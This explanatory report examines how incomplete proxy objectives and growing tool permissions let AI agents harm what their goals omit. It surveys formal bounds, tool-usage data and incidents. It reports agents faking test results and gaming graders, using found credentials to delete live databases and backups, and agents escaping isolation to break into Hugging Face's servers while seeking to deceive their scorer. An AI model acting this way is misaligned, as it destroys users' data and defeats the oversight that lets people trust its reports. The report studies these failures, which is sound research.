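In the electricity-grid example, an outcome is the whole future sequence of prompts, incoming data and logs. A coding agent loosens the shutdown thresholds to reduce outages. Because the proxy also rewards passing regular simulation tests, the agent edits the simulator so that the altered code passes. Loosening the thresholds raises the risk of a large blackout, which the proxy omits, and editing the simulator fakes test results that the proxy rewards. An incompetent agent would be safe because the utility's staff would probably reject its random changes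 to the code.

In this model, a result is catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold that lies between two benchmarks. The "contemporary value" is the best average result of any policy chosen without information about the environment or people's wishes. For the grid, it is roughly the value of carrying on as now. The "primordial value" is the best average result when a fully capable agent maximizes an objective chosen without that information. It is usually far lower than the contemporary value.

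The paper calls a capable agent's best chance of bringing about an outcome the attainability of that outcome. In the *D*/*p* bound on the information that a safe proxy must carry, *p* is the attainability, averaged over possible environments, of the most attainable outcome, and

*D* = *V* log₂(*V*/*q*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *q*)).

*V* is the safety threshold, and *q* is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the result behind it.

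A simplified version of the proof shows why *p* is in the denominator. Suppose the outcomes are sorted at random into 1/*p* groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The agent will pick the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. Since the designer doesn't know which group will be attainable, the proxy must rank a good outcome highest in every group. This takes *D* bits per group, or *D*/*p* bits in total. The designer is in effect writing a contingency plan, with a fallback for every case in which the preferred outcome is impossible.

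### More reach can lower the bound

It is tempting to read this theorem as proof that an agent with more reach needs a more detailed objective. The formula doesn't support that. When an agent can bring about outcomes more reliably, *p* rises and the bound falls. With *V* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits, which gives these results:

| Highest average attainability, *p* | Information the proxy must carry, at least |
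|---|---|
| One in a billion | 4 billion bits |
| One in a million | 4 million bits |
| One in a thousand | 4,000 bits |
| 1 | 4 bits |

If the agent could bring about any outcome, the designer would need to name only one good outcome. The large numbers arise because the designer is uncertain which outcomes will be possible.

The bound also depends on the single most attainable outcome. If the grid agent can always shut everything down and leave an empty log, *p* is close to 1 and the bound is only 4 bits, however hard it is to attain anything else. Since this is a lower bound, more than 4 bits may still be needed.

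Wider reach can also increase *D*, because an agent with more power and an arbitrary objective can do more damage, which lowers *q*. But a thousandfold fall in *q*, from 0.001 to one in a million, only raises *D* from about 4 bits to 9, whereas a thousandfold rise in *p* cuts the bound to a thousandth of its previous size.

Much of the difficulty arises because the model distinguishes outcomes so finely. No agent can make a year of customer requests arrive in one exact order, so any particular record of them has a tiny attainability for reasons unrelated to safety. Most of that detail doesn't matter to anyone. Marklund and colleagues allow for this in the extension that groups similar outcomes and uses *p* for the attainability of a whole group.

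They argue that the bound would still be enormous, because similar outcomes are probably about equally attainable. In a world without chance, if either all of a group's outcomes are attainable or none are, the group is no easier to reach than any one of its members. But this all-or-nothing assumption is extreme. If a group instead contains 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one is attainable is about one in a thousand, and the bound falls from 4 million bits to 4,000. A broad group such as "no large blackout this year" contains a vast number of records, and grid operators reach it in most years.

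### Do people's values leave a mark on the world?

The theorem needs another kind of independence as well. Which outcomes are attainable must carry no information about which outcomes people value.

The later paper *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) casts doubt on this, giving three reasons why the course the world would take without the agent usually reflects what people want. People have already improved their surroundings, they will go on doing so, and evolution has fitted human needs to existing conditions such as the oxygen in the air. The paper therefore measures catastrophe by how far an agent moves the world from that course towards a state unrelated to human preferences.

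This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem outright, because that theorem allows harmless policies to be common and restricts only the set of outcomes that a capable agent could reach. But that set probably reflects people's values too. Engineers give a grid physical breakers so that faulty software can't easily destroy a transformer, so an agent confined to the software can reach fewer terrible outcomes than it could if the set were independent of people's values. Letting the agent change the protective equipment would remove some of that advantage. This is a reason to think that wider reach makes a weak objective more dangerous, but it comes from a failure of the theorem's assumptions, not from the theorem itself.

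The theorem's result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose the designer tells the grid agent only to keep the grid running as it found it. This instruction contains no information about the particular people the grid serves, so under the theorem's assumptions, maximizing it would on average do no better than maximizing a random objective. But in practice, maximizing it would preserve most of what the engineers built, unless the agent found a way to fake compliance. The primordial value, which is defined by the best objective of this kind, might then be close to the contemporary value, leaving little room for the threshold between them.

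### Why a little optimization can help

Goldilocks' Law, the result that some limited optimization of some proxy beats the best uninformed behaviour, has a short proof. Take a proxy equal to a small multiple η of the true reward plus random noise. With a small enough η, the proxy carries arbitrarily little information. The agent starts from a uniform mixture of the best uninformed policies and shifts slightly towards those with higher proxy scores. The noise cancels out on average, and true reward rises at a rate of η times the variance of true reward among those policies. The law therefore requires that some of these policies earn more true reward than others in the actual environment.

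The guaranteed gain can be very small. If the agent starts with two equally likely policies whose true rewards are 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.01. With η at 0.1, true reward initially rises by only 0.001 per unit of optimization pressure.

The proof assumes a noisy proxy, whose errors are unrelated to what people value, but its formula also applies to an incomplete proxy, which omits something they value. Suppose true reward is *x* + *y* and the proxy is *x*. The initial rate of change in true reward is then the variance of *x* plus the covariance of *x* and *y* among the starting policies. A little optimization helps unless *y* tends to fall by more than one unit for each unit that *x* rises. For example, true reward rises at first if an agent begins saving money by deleting idle servers, but falls from the first step if the agent usually saves money by deleting backups.

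### What the two papers mean by capability and reach

Both papers connect danger to more powerful agents, but they are measuring different things.

| | Wang and Huang | Marklund and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The amount of effort the agent can spend | Exact knowledge of the environment and full maximization of the proxy |
| Reach | The number of tools, and the quality variables they add | The outcomes the agent can bring about, and how reliably |
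| Harm | Less true utility than the best division of effort would give | Average true reward below a safety threshold |
| Effect of more capability | Better work on every variable, up to a conjectured threshold | Can turn harmless behaviour into catastrophe |
| Effect of more reach | Lower coverage, if checks don't keep up | A smaller lower bound, if attainability rises |

An agent in Wang and Huang's model can neglect a variable but can't damage it, because quality starts at zero and only rises with effort. If the agent in the 20-variable example had 80 units of effort instead of 20, the quality of each unchecked variable would double, from 0.63 to 1.26. That is better than the 1.00 a perfectly aligned agent would achieve with 20 units. Their theorem therefore describes careless work better than it describes damage such as deleted backups.

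Counting tools is also a poor way to measure reach. IBM's read-only cloud agent has six data queries, which gives it at least nine quality variables if α is 0.2, yet it can't change any servers. An agent with only a command line has one tool and might be able to delete everything. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) uses a different measure, the number of tasks and agents. It proves that nobody can efficiently guarantee alignment when there are too many of either, and recommends keeping the set of tasks small, though an agent with few tasks can still have very broad permissions.

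Suppose the company changes one setting so that the agent's existing delete command also works on the monthly archive. The number of tools stays the same, so coverage in Wang and Huang's model doesn't change. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the agent can now bring about outcomes it couldn't before, which may raise *p* but can't lower it. Of the models discussed so far, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's represents the new danger most directly, because the floor for backups drops to zero.

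## How far do deployed AI agents reach?

Whether the office agent can delete the monthly archive depends on a single permission setting, and no public count of such settings exists. Researchers have instead studied the tools that developers offer to agents and the permissions that come with commercial products, both of which are evidence of granted reach. They have also studied the actions that agents take in use, which are evidence of exercised reach.

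### Tools that read and tools that write

Most public data on tools concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting language models to other software. Developers can publish MCP servers, small programs that each offer one or more tools, to let agents use services such as a calendar or a payment system. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers, covering November 2024 to February 2026. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent.

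Only 36 percent of the tools were action tools, but their share of developers' monthly downloads rose from 27 percent to 65 percent over the 16 months. Tools that control a browser or a whole computer accounted for most of the increase.

The 65 percent is based on installations, so it may differ from the share of agents' behaviour that changes something. Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the servers and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. A server with five tools for reading and fifteen for writing therefore adds fifteen action "uses" even if the agent only reads. The figure is good evidence that developers are giving agents more ways to act, but only weak evidence of how often agents use them.

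General-purpose tools such as browsers and command lines rose from 41 percent of all downloads to half by the end of the period. The reach of these tools depends on the access they are given. A browser, for example, lets an agent change whatever the logged-in accounts can change, so the same download may give one agent access to a news site and another access to a company's cloud console.

Stein also counted 47 public servers with payment tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. This 34-fold rise roughly matched the 36-fold rise in the number of tools of all kinds. Software development and other IT work still account for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together account for 18 percent of the tools and 5 percent of the downloads.

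Published tools are not always used. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) covered 8,401 projects and classified more than half as low-value or abandoned. Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, found 33,319 related repositories on GitHub, with growth peaking in March 2026. Agents' reach could still be growing even if growth in public tools has slowed, because agents can increasingly write the tools they need, and a tool written for a single job may never appear in a public list. In February 2026, 62 percent of new servers in Stein's data showed signs of AI help, up from 6 percent thirteen months earlier.

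### What commercial products allow

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Twelve are chat applications with tools, five control a browser or device, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build their own agents. All 30 can write to a computer, but this was a condition for inclusion, so the Index can't show what share of agents are read-only. It does show how differently products handle write access.

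Developers document a sandbox or virtual machine for nine of the 30 agents. This is an isolated environment that keeps mistakes from affecting other systems, but the isolation is often partial. ChatGPT Agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, but its browser acts on live websites. HubSpot's business agents mostly work on a company's internal databases and tools, which Staufer and colleagues describe as a natural sandbox because it limits the effect on the outside world. That limit would not protect the finance director's backups, which are internal.

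Products also differ in when they ask a person for permission. Three command-line agents ask before sensitive operations such as editing files, while four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. ChatGPT Agent stops for approval at checkout, whereas Perplexity's Comet browser works by itself once it has a task. On six of the business platforms, an event such as a new email can trigger an agent run with no human involvement.

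Even when a product keeps people involved, their involvement may not prevent harm. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) identifies three kinds of human control: approval before an action, lists of allowed actions, and logs. A log might help people find out that an agent deleted their backups, but it wouldn't stop the agent from deleting them.

Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and didn't test how the agents behave, so some products may have safeguards that their developers never described. The researchers found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety. Only four agents had a system card (a developer's report on tests and risks) that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model.

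### What agents do with their permissions

The best public evidence on what deployed agents actually do comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) that customers' agents made in late 2025 and early 2026, and had its model Claude classify them. Nearly half were for software engineering, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. About 80 percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73 percent appeared to involve a human in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

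About 8,000 actions in the sample, or 0.8 percent, were irreversible, but the share of whole tasks that include an irreversible action is higher. If these actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55 percent chance of taking at least one that was irreversible. They are probably concentrated in certain jobs, since an agent that answers customers sends emails all day and one that edits code may never send any.

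Reversibility is also hard to judge from a single call. Deleting a file is reversible if another copy exists, but Claude saw only the agent's instructions and conversation, not the customer's storage. The figure for human involvement is an upper bound because Claude sometimes concluded that a human was involved when none was. Anthropic couldn't distinguish live systems from tests. For example, some agents appeared to trade cryptocurrency, but the data doesn't show whether the trades went through. Many of the riskiest actions looked like security evaluations.

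People supervise agents less on harder tasks. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 percent of those on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

Approval habits are easiest to study in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asks users before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports a 93 percent approval rate. Most of a coding agent's requests may deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

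Many users stop answering approval requests altogether. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent by 750 sessions. Growing trust probably explains some of the increase, but people who go on to use the tool 750 times may have been more permissive from the start.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic suggests these users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This works well for a code edit that someone can undo, but badly when an agent deletes the last backup, which may be gone before anyone interrupts.

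Other products replace the user's approval with a second model's. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has a mode in which a classifier reviews actions that its sandbox and its lists of allowed commands don't already cover. The classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews. When it blocks one, it first sends the agent an explanation so that the agent can try something safer. Only about 7 percent of chats in this mode interrupt the user.

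### How long agents run, and how many at once

Most unattended runs in Claude Code are short. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted, and the median turn in Anthropic's data was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 percent of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, though that threshold later fell somewhat. A survey that Stein cites found that 68 percent of organisations deploying agents typically allowed no more than ten steps before a human intervened.

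These limits restrict the useful work an agent can do more than the damage it can cause. For example, ten steps are too few to reorganize a cloud account, but an agent could delete the account's backups in fewer.

Agents inside AI companies run for much longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that by October the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, equivalent to almost two agents running day and night for each person. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents at once, which leaves them less time to check what each agent is doing.

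Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

### Permissions without the skill to use them

Agents with this much freedom still often fail to finish a job alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with no human intervention. The figure in March was 23 percent. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 percent to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

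Agents finished some of the other 54 percent of the shorter tasks with human help. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could explain part of the improvement since March.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems but only 25 percent of the time at writing code that serves models to users. Both jobs can require access to much the same computers, so an agent may have equally broad permissions for both, even though it usually fails at the second.

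This mismatch is common because companies grant permissions by account and tool, while an agent's skill varies from task to task. The office agent needs permission to delete servers before it can remove an idle one. That permission usually also covers servers that only look idle, such as one a colleague starts once a quarter to produce the accounts. Cloud systems can restrict a permission to particular servers, but someone would first have to work out which ones are safe to delete, which is the job the company gave the agent.

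Doing a job well is also much harder than doing damage. An agent that gets each step of a 20-step task right 96 percent of the time will complete the whole task only about 44 percent of the time. But a single wrong command can delete a backup, whether or not the other 19 steps made sense.

Clumsy mistakes, like random ones, don't tend in any particular direction, but some do much more harm than others. An extra copy of a file costs a few cents, while a lost backup may be irreplaceable. An agent with wide permissions can therefore do harm even if it isn't optimizing hard, and a deleted database alone is not evidence that the agent was pushing a variable left out of its objective to an extreme.

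Anthropic concludes that people grant agents less autonomy than the models could handle, which seems to be the opposite lesson. It compares turns of about 45 minutes with an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. As Anthropic acknowledges, the two figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures how long an agent runs and the other measures how hard a task is for a person. A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard for an agent that can delete things. Both lessons can be true if people interrupt agents sooner than necessary but give them broader permissions than the work requires.

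### Which omitted variables are exposed?

Current agents can affect some kinds of variables far more than others.

| Omitted variable | How far agents can push it | What usually limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Files and code | To deletion, on any machine where they have a command line | Sandboxes, approval prompts, other copies |
| Databases and customer records | To deletion or corruption, where they hold an account with write access | Account permissions, backups |
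| Accounts and access settings | Far, if they can manage permissions or use stored passwords | Approval at login, separate credentials |
| Payments and purchases | Potentially far, but few agents appear to do this work | Approval at checkout, spending limits |
| Running costs of the agents themselves | Thousands of dollars a day for one user | Budgets, if anyone sets them |
| Colleagues' and strangers' time | Moderately, through messages and through work that needs checking | Spam filters, people who stop reading |
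| Physical equipment | Barely, outside a few laboratories and devices | Few connections, physical safeguards |
| Medical and legal decisions | Barely, except through people who follow their advice | Professional sign-off |

Running costs have risen quickly. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000. An agent told only to fix a bug has no reason to save money, so cost is an omitted variable in many of these tasks. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI attributes the growth partly to more expensive models and to changes in how agents behave. But it isn't clear that the spending is harmful. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the agents.

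Agents can both save and take up other people's time. OpenAI found that researchers were posting fewer requests for technical help in one of its main support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours because agents were solving the problems instead. But researchers also complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. On October 6, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day after a sign error came to light, and revised fourteen others. When an agent's task ends with producing a result, someone else has to check it.

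Agents have the least reach over physical equipment. In Stein's data, tools for industrial, logistics, healthcare, public safety and a few other kinds of work make up about 5 percent of the total and less than 1 percent of downloads. Public servers exist for navigating drones and managing medication, but the medical tools tend to support less consequential work, such as processing images rather than authorizing prescriptions. Anthropic's sample included a group of tool calls about moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory, though these may have been simulated.

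These counts may understate agents' physical reach because they group tools by purpose, not by what the tools are connected to. They treat a command line as a software tool even if the computer it operates controls a pump.

Private use is even harder to see. Stein's data excludes tools that companies build for themselves, and the Index excludes products that are available only inside a company. Anthropic can see its customers' tool calls but not whether someone reviews the results afterwards. The internal reports from OpenAI and Anthropic cover some private use, but AI laboratories are unlikely to be typical of other employers. The reports give figures on hours, spending and success rates, but not what each agent had permission to change. They also don't reliably capture what agents do beyond their permissions. In one such case, OpenAI discovered on July 20 that agents had compromised its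 own research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments.

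## Have AI systems damaged what their objectives left out?

AI agents have certainly damaged things that people cared about. In 2026, news outlets reported that coding agents had wiped a company's database and the finished edit of a television season, and OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But an agent can also do harm by making a mistake or ignoring an instruction, and a more complete objective would not have prevented that. Four questions help to tell these cases apart:

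1. Was the harmed variable missing from the objective?
2. Could the agent reach it only because someone had added a tool or permission?
3. Did harming it raise the agent's score, or was the harm incidental?
4. Did the variable go to an extreme?

If the cloud agent deletes every backup after the company lets it delete storage, the answer to all four questions is yes, but few real cases are this clear.

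### Simulated agents with flawed rewards

The closest examples come from simulations. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries many actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward. The agents drove cars in traffic, set pandemic restrictions, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes or played an Atari game. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies for the true reward, trained agents on them and then measured the true reward the agents earned. To see whether more capable agents did more harm, they also varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

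| Flaw | Proxy | Did larger networks earn less true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Traffic: too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Wrong weight | Traffic: too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes |
| Wrong weight | Pandemic: too little weight on public health | No |
| Wrong weight | Atari: too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Substitute | Traffic: average speed instead of commuting time | Yes |
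| Substitute | Atari: survival without shooting instead of points | No |
| Omission | Traffic: speed counted only near a merge | Yes |
| Omission | Pandemic: no political cost | Yes |
| Omission | Diabetes: health risk without the price of treatment | Yes |

True reward fell with all three proxies that leave something out, but with only one of the four that use a wrong weight. This fits the earlier calculation, in which even a badly wrong weight gave some protection that omission did not. The support is weak because Pan and colleagues chose the proxies by hand. The Atari agent with the wrong weight also lost true reward when they trained it longer instead of enlarging its network.

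The traffic omission is the most relevant to agents' growing reach. A city that can't afford to measure speeds on every road might measure them only on highways, and a system that optimizes highway speeds can push congestion onto local streets. In the simulation, the proxy counted speeds only near a merge, although the agents' cars could hold up traffic elsewhere. One of the researchers judged 16 agents trained on this proxy by their true reward, and labelled nine problematic and seven acceptable. The damage appeared suddenly once the agents' neural networks passed a certain size, so tests on smaller ones would have given little warning.

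In the pandemic simulation, the agent could raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions each day. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals filled up. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, as the proxy rewarded. But the proxy left out political cost, and strict rules may cause unrest when people can't yet see much illness. The agent did increase political cost to get a better score, but whether the result was worse depends on how much weight one gives to public anger, and many people would prefer the larger network's policy.

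The diabetes agent's results are similarly ambiguous. Larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger network's treatment still cost more overall, which is a harm only if the patient has to pay for it.

Neither of these omitted variables went to an extreme. The proxy included blood sugar, which unlimited insulin would push dangerously low, and this limited how much the agent could spend on insulin. The most extreme behaviour came from average speed, one of the substitute measures. Cars controlled by smaller neural networks still merged onto the highway, and only those controlled by larger ones blocked the ramp, as the cars did in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment.

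### Finer control over the same cars

Pan and colleagues also tested something close to reach by varying how precisely the traffic agent could set its cars' acceleration. They kept the network the same size and rounded each choice to a coarser or finer scale. With finer control, the proxy score stayed roughly constant while true reward fell. Lowering the floor had much the same effect in Neth's two-variable world.

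The pattern was weaker when the pandemic agent was given better information. As the simulated authorities tested more of the population, the agent's proxy score stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly.

Each result comes from a single simulation. Finer control let the agent drive the cars more precisely, but it didn't give the agent any new variables to affect, since the cars could already block the road. The experiment is therefore evidence about how far an agent can push a variable it can already affect, but not about what happens when a new tool gives it access to another one.

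### Recommendation systems

Recommendation systems affect far more people than any office agent. Pan and colleagues mention them to explain why flawed proxies matter. Engineers would like to optimize users' well-being, but it is hard to measure, so they use clicks or watch time instead. Pan and colleagues cite earlier research finding that YouTube's emphasis on watch time had harmed user satisfaction and that the site had recommended extreme political content.

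If the system ranks videos by watch time alone, its objective omits viewers' well-being. Harming well-being could even raise the score, since an upsetting video may hold people's attention. But these examples are weaker evidence than the simulations, because Pan and colleagues report no measurements of their own for YouTube, and heavy viewers may be less satisfied for reasons unrelated to the ranking. Randomly assigning people to an engagement-based or a chronological feed and comparing the two groups would address that second problem.

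The word "extreme" can also mislead here. It describes the politics of some videos, and doesn't mean that users' well-being fell to its lowest possible value. People can close the app when they stop enjoying it, which also reduces watch time.

### Side effects in office tasks

By contrast, most of the side effects found in tests of language-model agents don't help the agent's score. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorized, and a program checks separately whether the agent met the goal and whether it made any unauthorized changes. For example, a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also adds a comment to an internal ticket.

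Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each attempted every task once. They made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of runs, with rates ranging from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. About half of the runs with unauthorized changes had effects outside the company, such as an email to the wrong person.

Among successful runs, 12.8 percent included an unauthorized change. This figure overstates how often agents complete the requested task but also do something extra, because it includes 45 tasks in which the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question before changing anything. These tasks have no goal that the agent could fail to meet, so a run counts as successful even when the agent guesses instead of asking. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unauthorized change.

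The paper also reports about twice as many unauthorized changes when the target was part of a series or thread, or had related items in another tool. That sounds like evidence that more connected tools lead to more side effects. But the published rates and task counts can be used to separate the ambiguous tasks from the rest:

| Position of the target | All tasks | Ambiguous tasks | Other tasks (calculated) |
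|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Outside recipients involved | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Part of a series, thread or parent ticket | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.6% |
| Related items in another tool | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |

Links between tools made a difference only when the request was ambiguous. They seem to have made agents less likely to notice the ambiguity, or less willing to ask about it. When the request was clear, agents with linked tools damaged neighbouring items no more often than agents without the links.

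Ambiguous tasks account for 192 of the 337 runs with unauthorized changes. The agent had been told in all of these to ask a question instead of guessing, so more than half of the total came from agents ignoring that instruction or failing to recognize the ambiguity. In the remaining runs, the agent acted on the wrong item (about 44), sent unwanted notifications or caused similar side effects (38), or did more than the user requested (63). The extra work didn't make the agent any more likely to meet the goal, so it looks more like misplaced helpfulness than like sacrificing one variable to improve another.

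The test also measures whether a change was permitted, not whether it did damage. An uninvited comment on a ticket may be harmless or even welcome. Three people reviewed a sample of the changes and reached a clear majority on 78 of them. That majority agreed with the program on 72.

Agents can also do harm by repeating an action that has already worked. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a study by Li in which leading agents repeated a change in 56 to 74 percent of cases where the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice. If the change is a payment, someone pays twice, and again the agent gains nothing from the repetition.

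### Faked results and broken rules

Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* measures harm that raises a score, but the agents mostly fake a variable that the task names. The tasks involve processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged records. In one, an agent had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. The agent read the checking program, saw that it never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

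Thirteen models from 2024 and 2025 had cheating rates ranging from 0 to 13.9 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rates, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained mainly by reinforcement learning, had the highest. When Thaman made the honest solution harder, so that it typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12, all 13 models cheated more. Measures such as removing the grader's files from the agent's workspace cut the average cheating rate from 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent and barely affected how often models succeeded honestly.

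Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Some increase is likely because a longer chain gives the agent more chances to cheat at least once. A 1.7 percent chance per step would produce the average rate of 8.1 percent at length five. But a constant chance per step would produce a steady rise rather than the jump at five. Thaman's explanation is that the fifth step is the first one that agents can't check for themselves. The kind of work therefore changes along with the length of the chain, while the tools stay the same.

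Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) did vary access to tools in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They gave two older models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, the same requests to transfer money, with and without a tool for doing so. The instructions limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger sum. With the tool, Llama broke or tried to break the rules in 63 percent of ordinary requests and 85 percent of requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral's rates were 0 and 76 percent.

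Neither model could make a prohibited transfer without the tool, so the experiment's design accounts for part of the difference. Llama's change in behavior is more informative. It always gave compliant answers when it could only talk, but often broke the same rules when it could act. Mistral sometimes recommended breaking the rules even without the tool, in up to 18 percent of some types of cases, although the paper's summary reports perfect compliance for both models.

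This experiment fits the idea that access turns a bad choice into a bad outcome. It doesn't test the effect of an incomplete objective, because the instructions stated the limit. It also compares having tools with having none, so it can't show what happens when an agent goes from ten tools to a hundred. No published experiment appears to vary the number of tools while keeping the model fixed, so Wang and Huang's prediction about larger tool sets remains untested.

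### Deleted databases

In the best-known accidents with coding agents, the agents deleted data. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent running in Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds and then apologized. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), a blog post that nobody seems to have verified, describes what is apparently the same case at a startup called PocketOS. In Smith's account, the agent was doing a routine task when it found a key to the company's cloud account in the code. It used the key to reach the live database, then deleted both the database and its backups.

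The loss resembles the one in the cloud example, but the cause was probably different. An agent told to cut a storage bill can do so by deleting data, but deleting a database usually doesn't help a coding agent complete a routine task.

Other cases point more directly to error. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy. Backups saved only part of the data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that an agent deleted the files because it mishandled junctions, which are folders that point to other folders. A program that empties a junction can delete files elsewhere. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* identifies the agent as Claude Code and says the deletion took 103 seconds, though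 it calls the event alleged.

None of the four deletions reported here is known to have happened because losing the data raised the agent's score. All of the losses were extreme, but their size is weak evidence about their cause, since a single mistaken command can empty a database.

These incidents are better evidence about reach. An agent that could only read data could not have deleted it. Antipov treats the Claude Opus 5 case as a lesson in the danger of unlimited permissions. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* concerns an agent with access to the server that held a finished season, the product of months of work. In both cases, people had granted the access. At PocketOS, if Smith is right, the agent extended its own reach by using a key it found.

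An agent's apology is not much help in finding the cause, because a language model can write a convincing explanation of its actions even when the explanation is wrong about what led to them. A record of the agent's task and what it did before the deletion would be more useful.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the incident with the fullest public record. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to obtain a secret code to prove it had hacked a test program. The agents were supposed to work alone without internet access, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

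OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine, and copied four private code repositories. They also obtained passwords and some internal data.

The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the secret codes without hacking the test programs. But they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained a code, so they looked for information that might help them deceive it. OpenAI had not set up that check.

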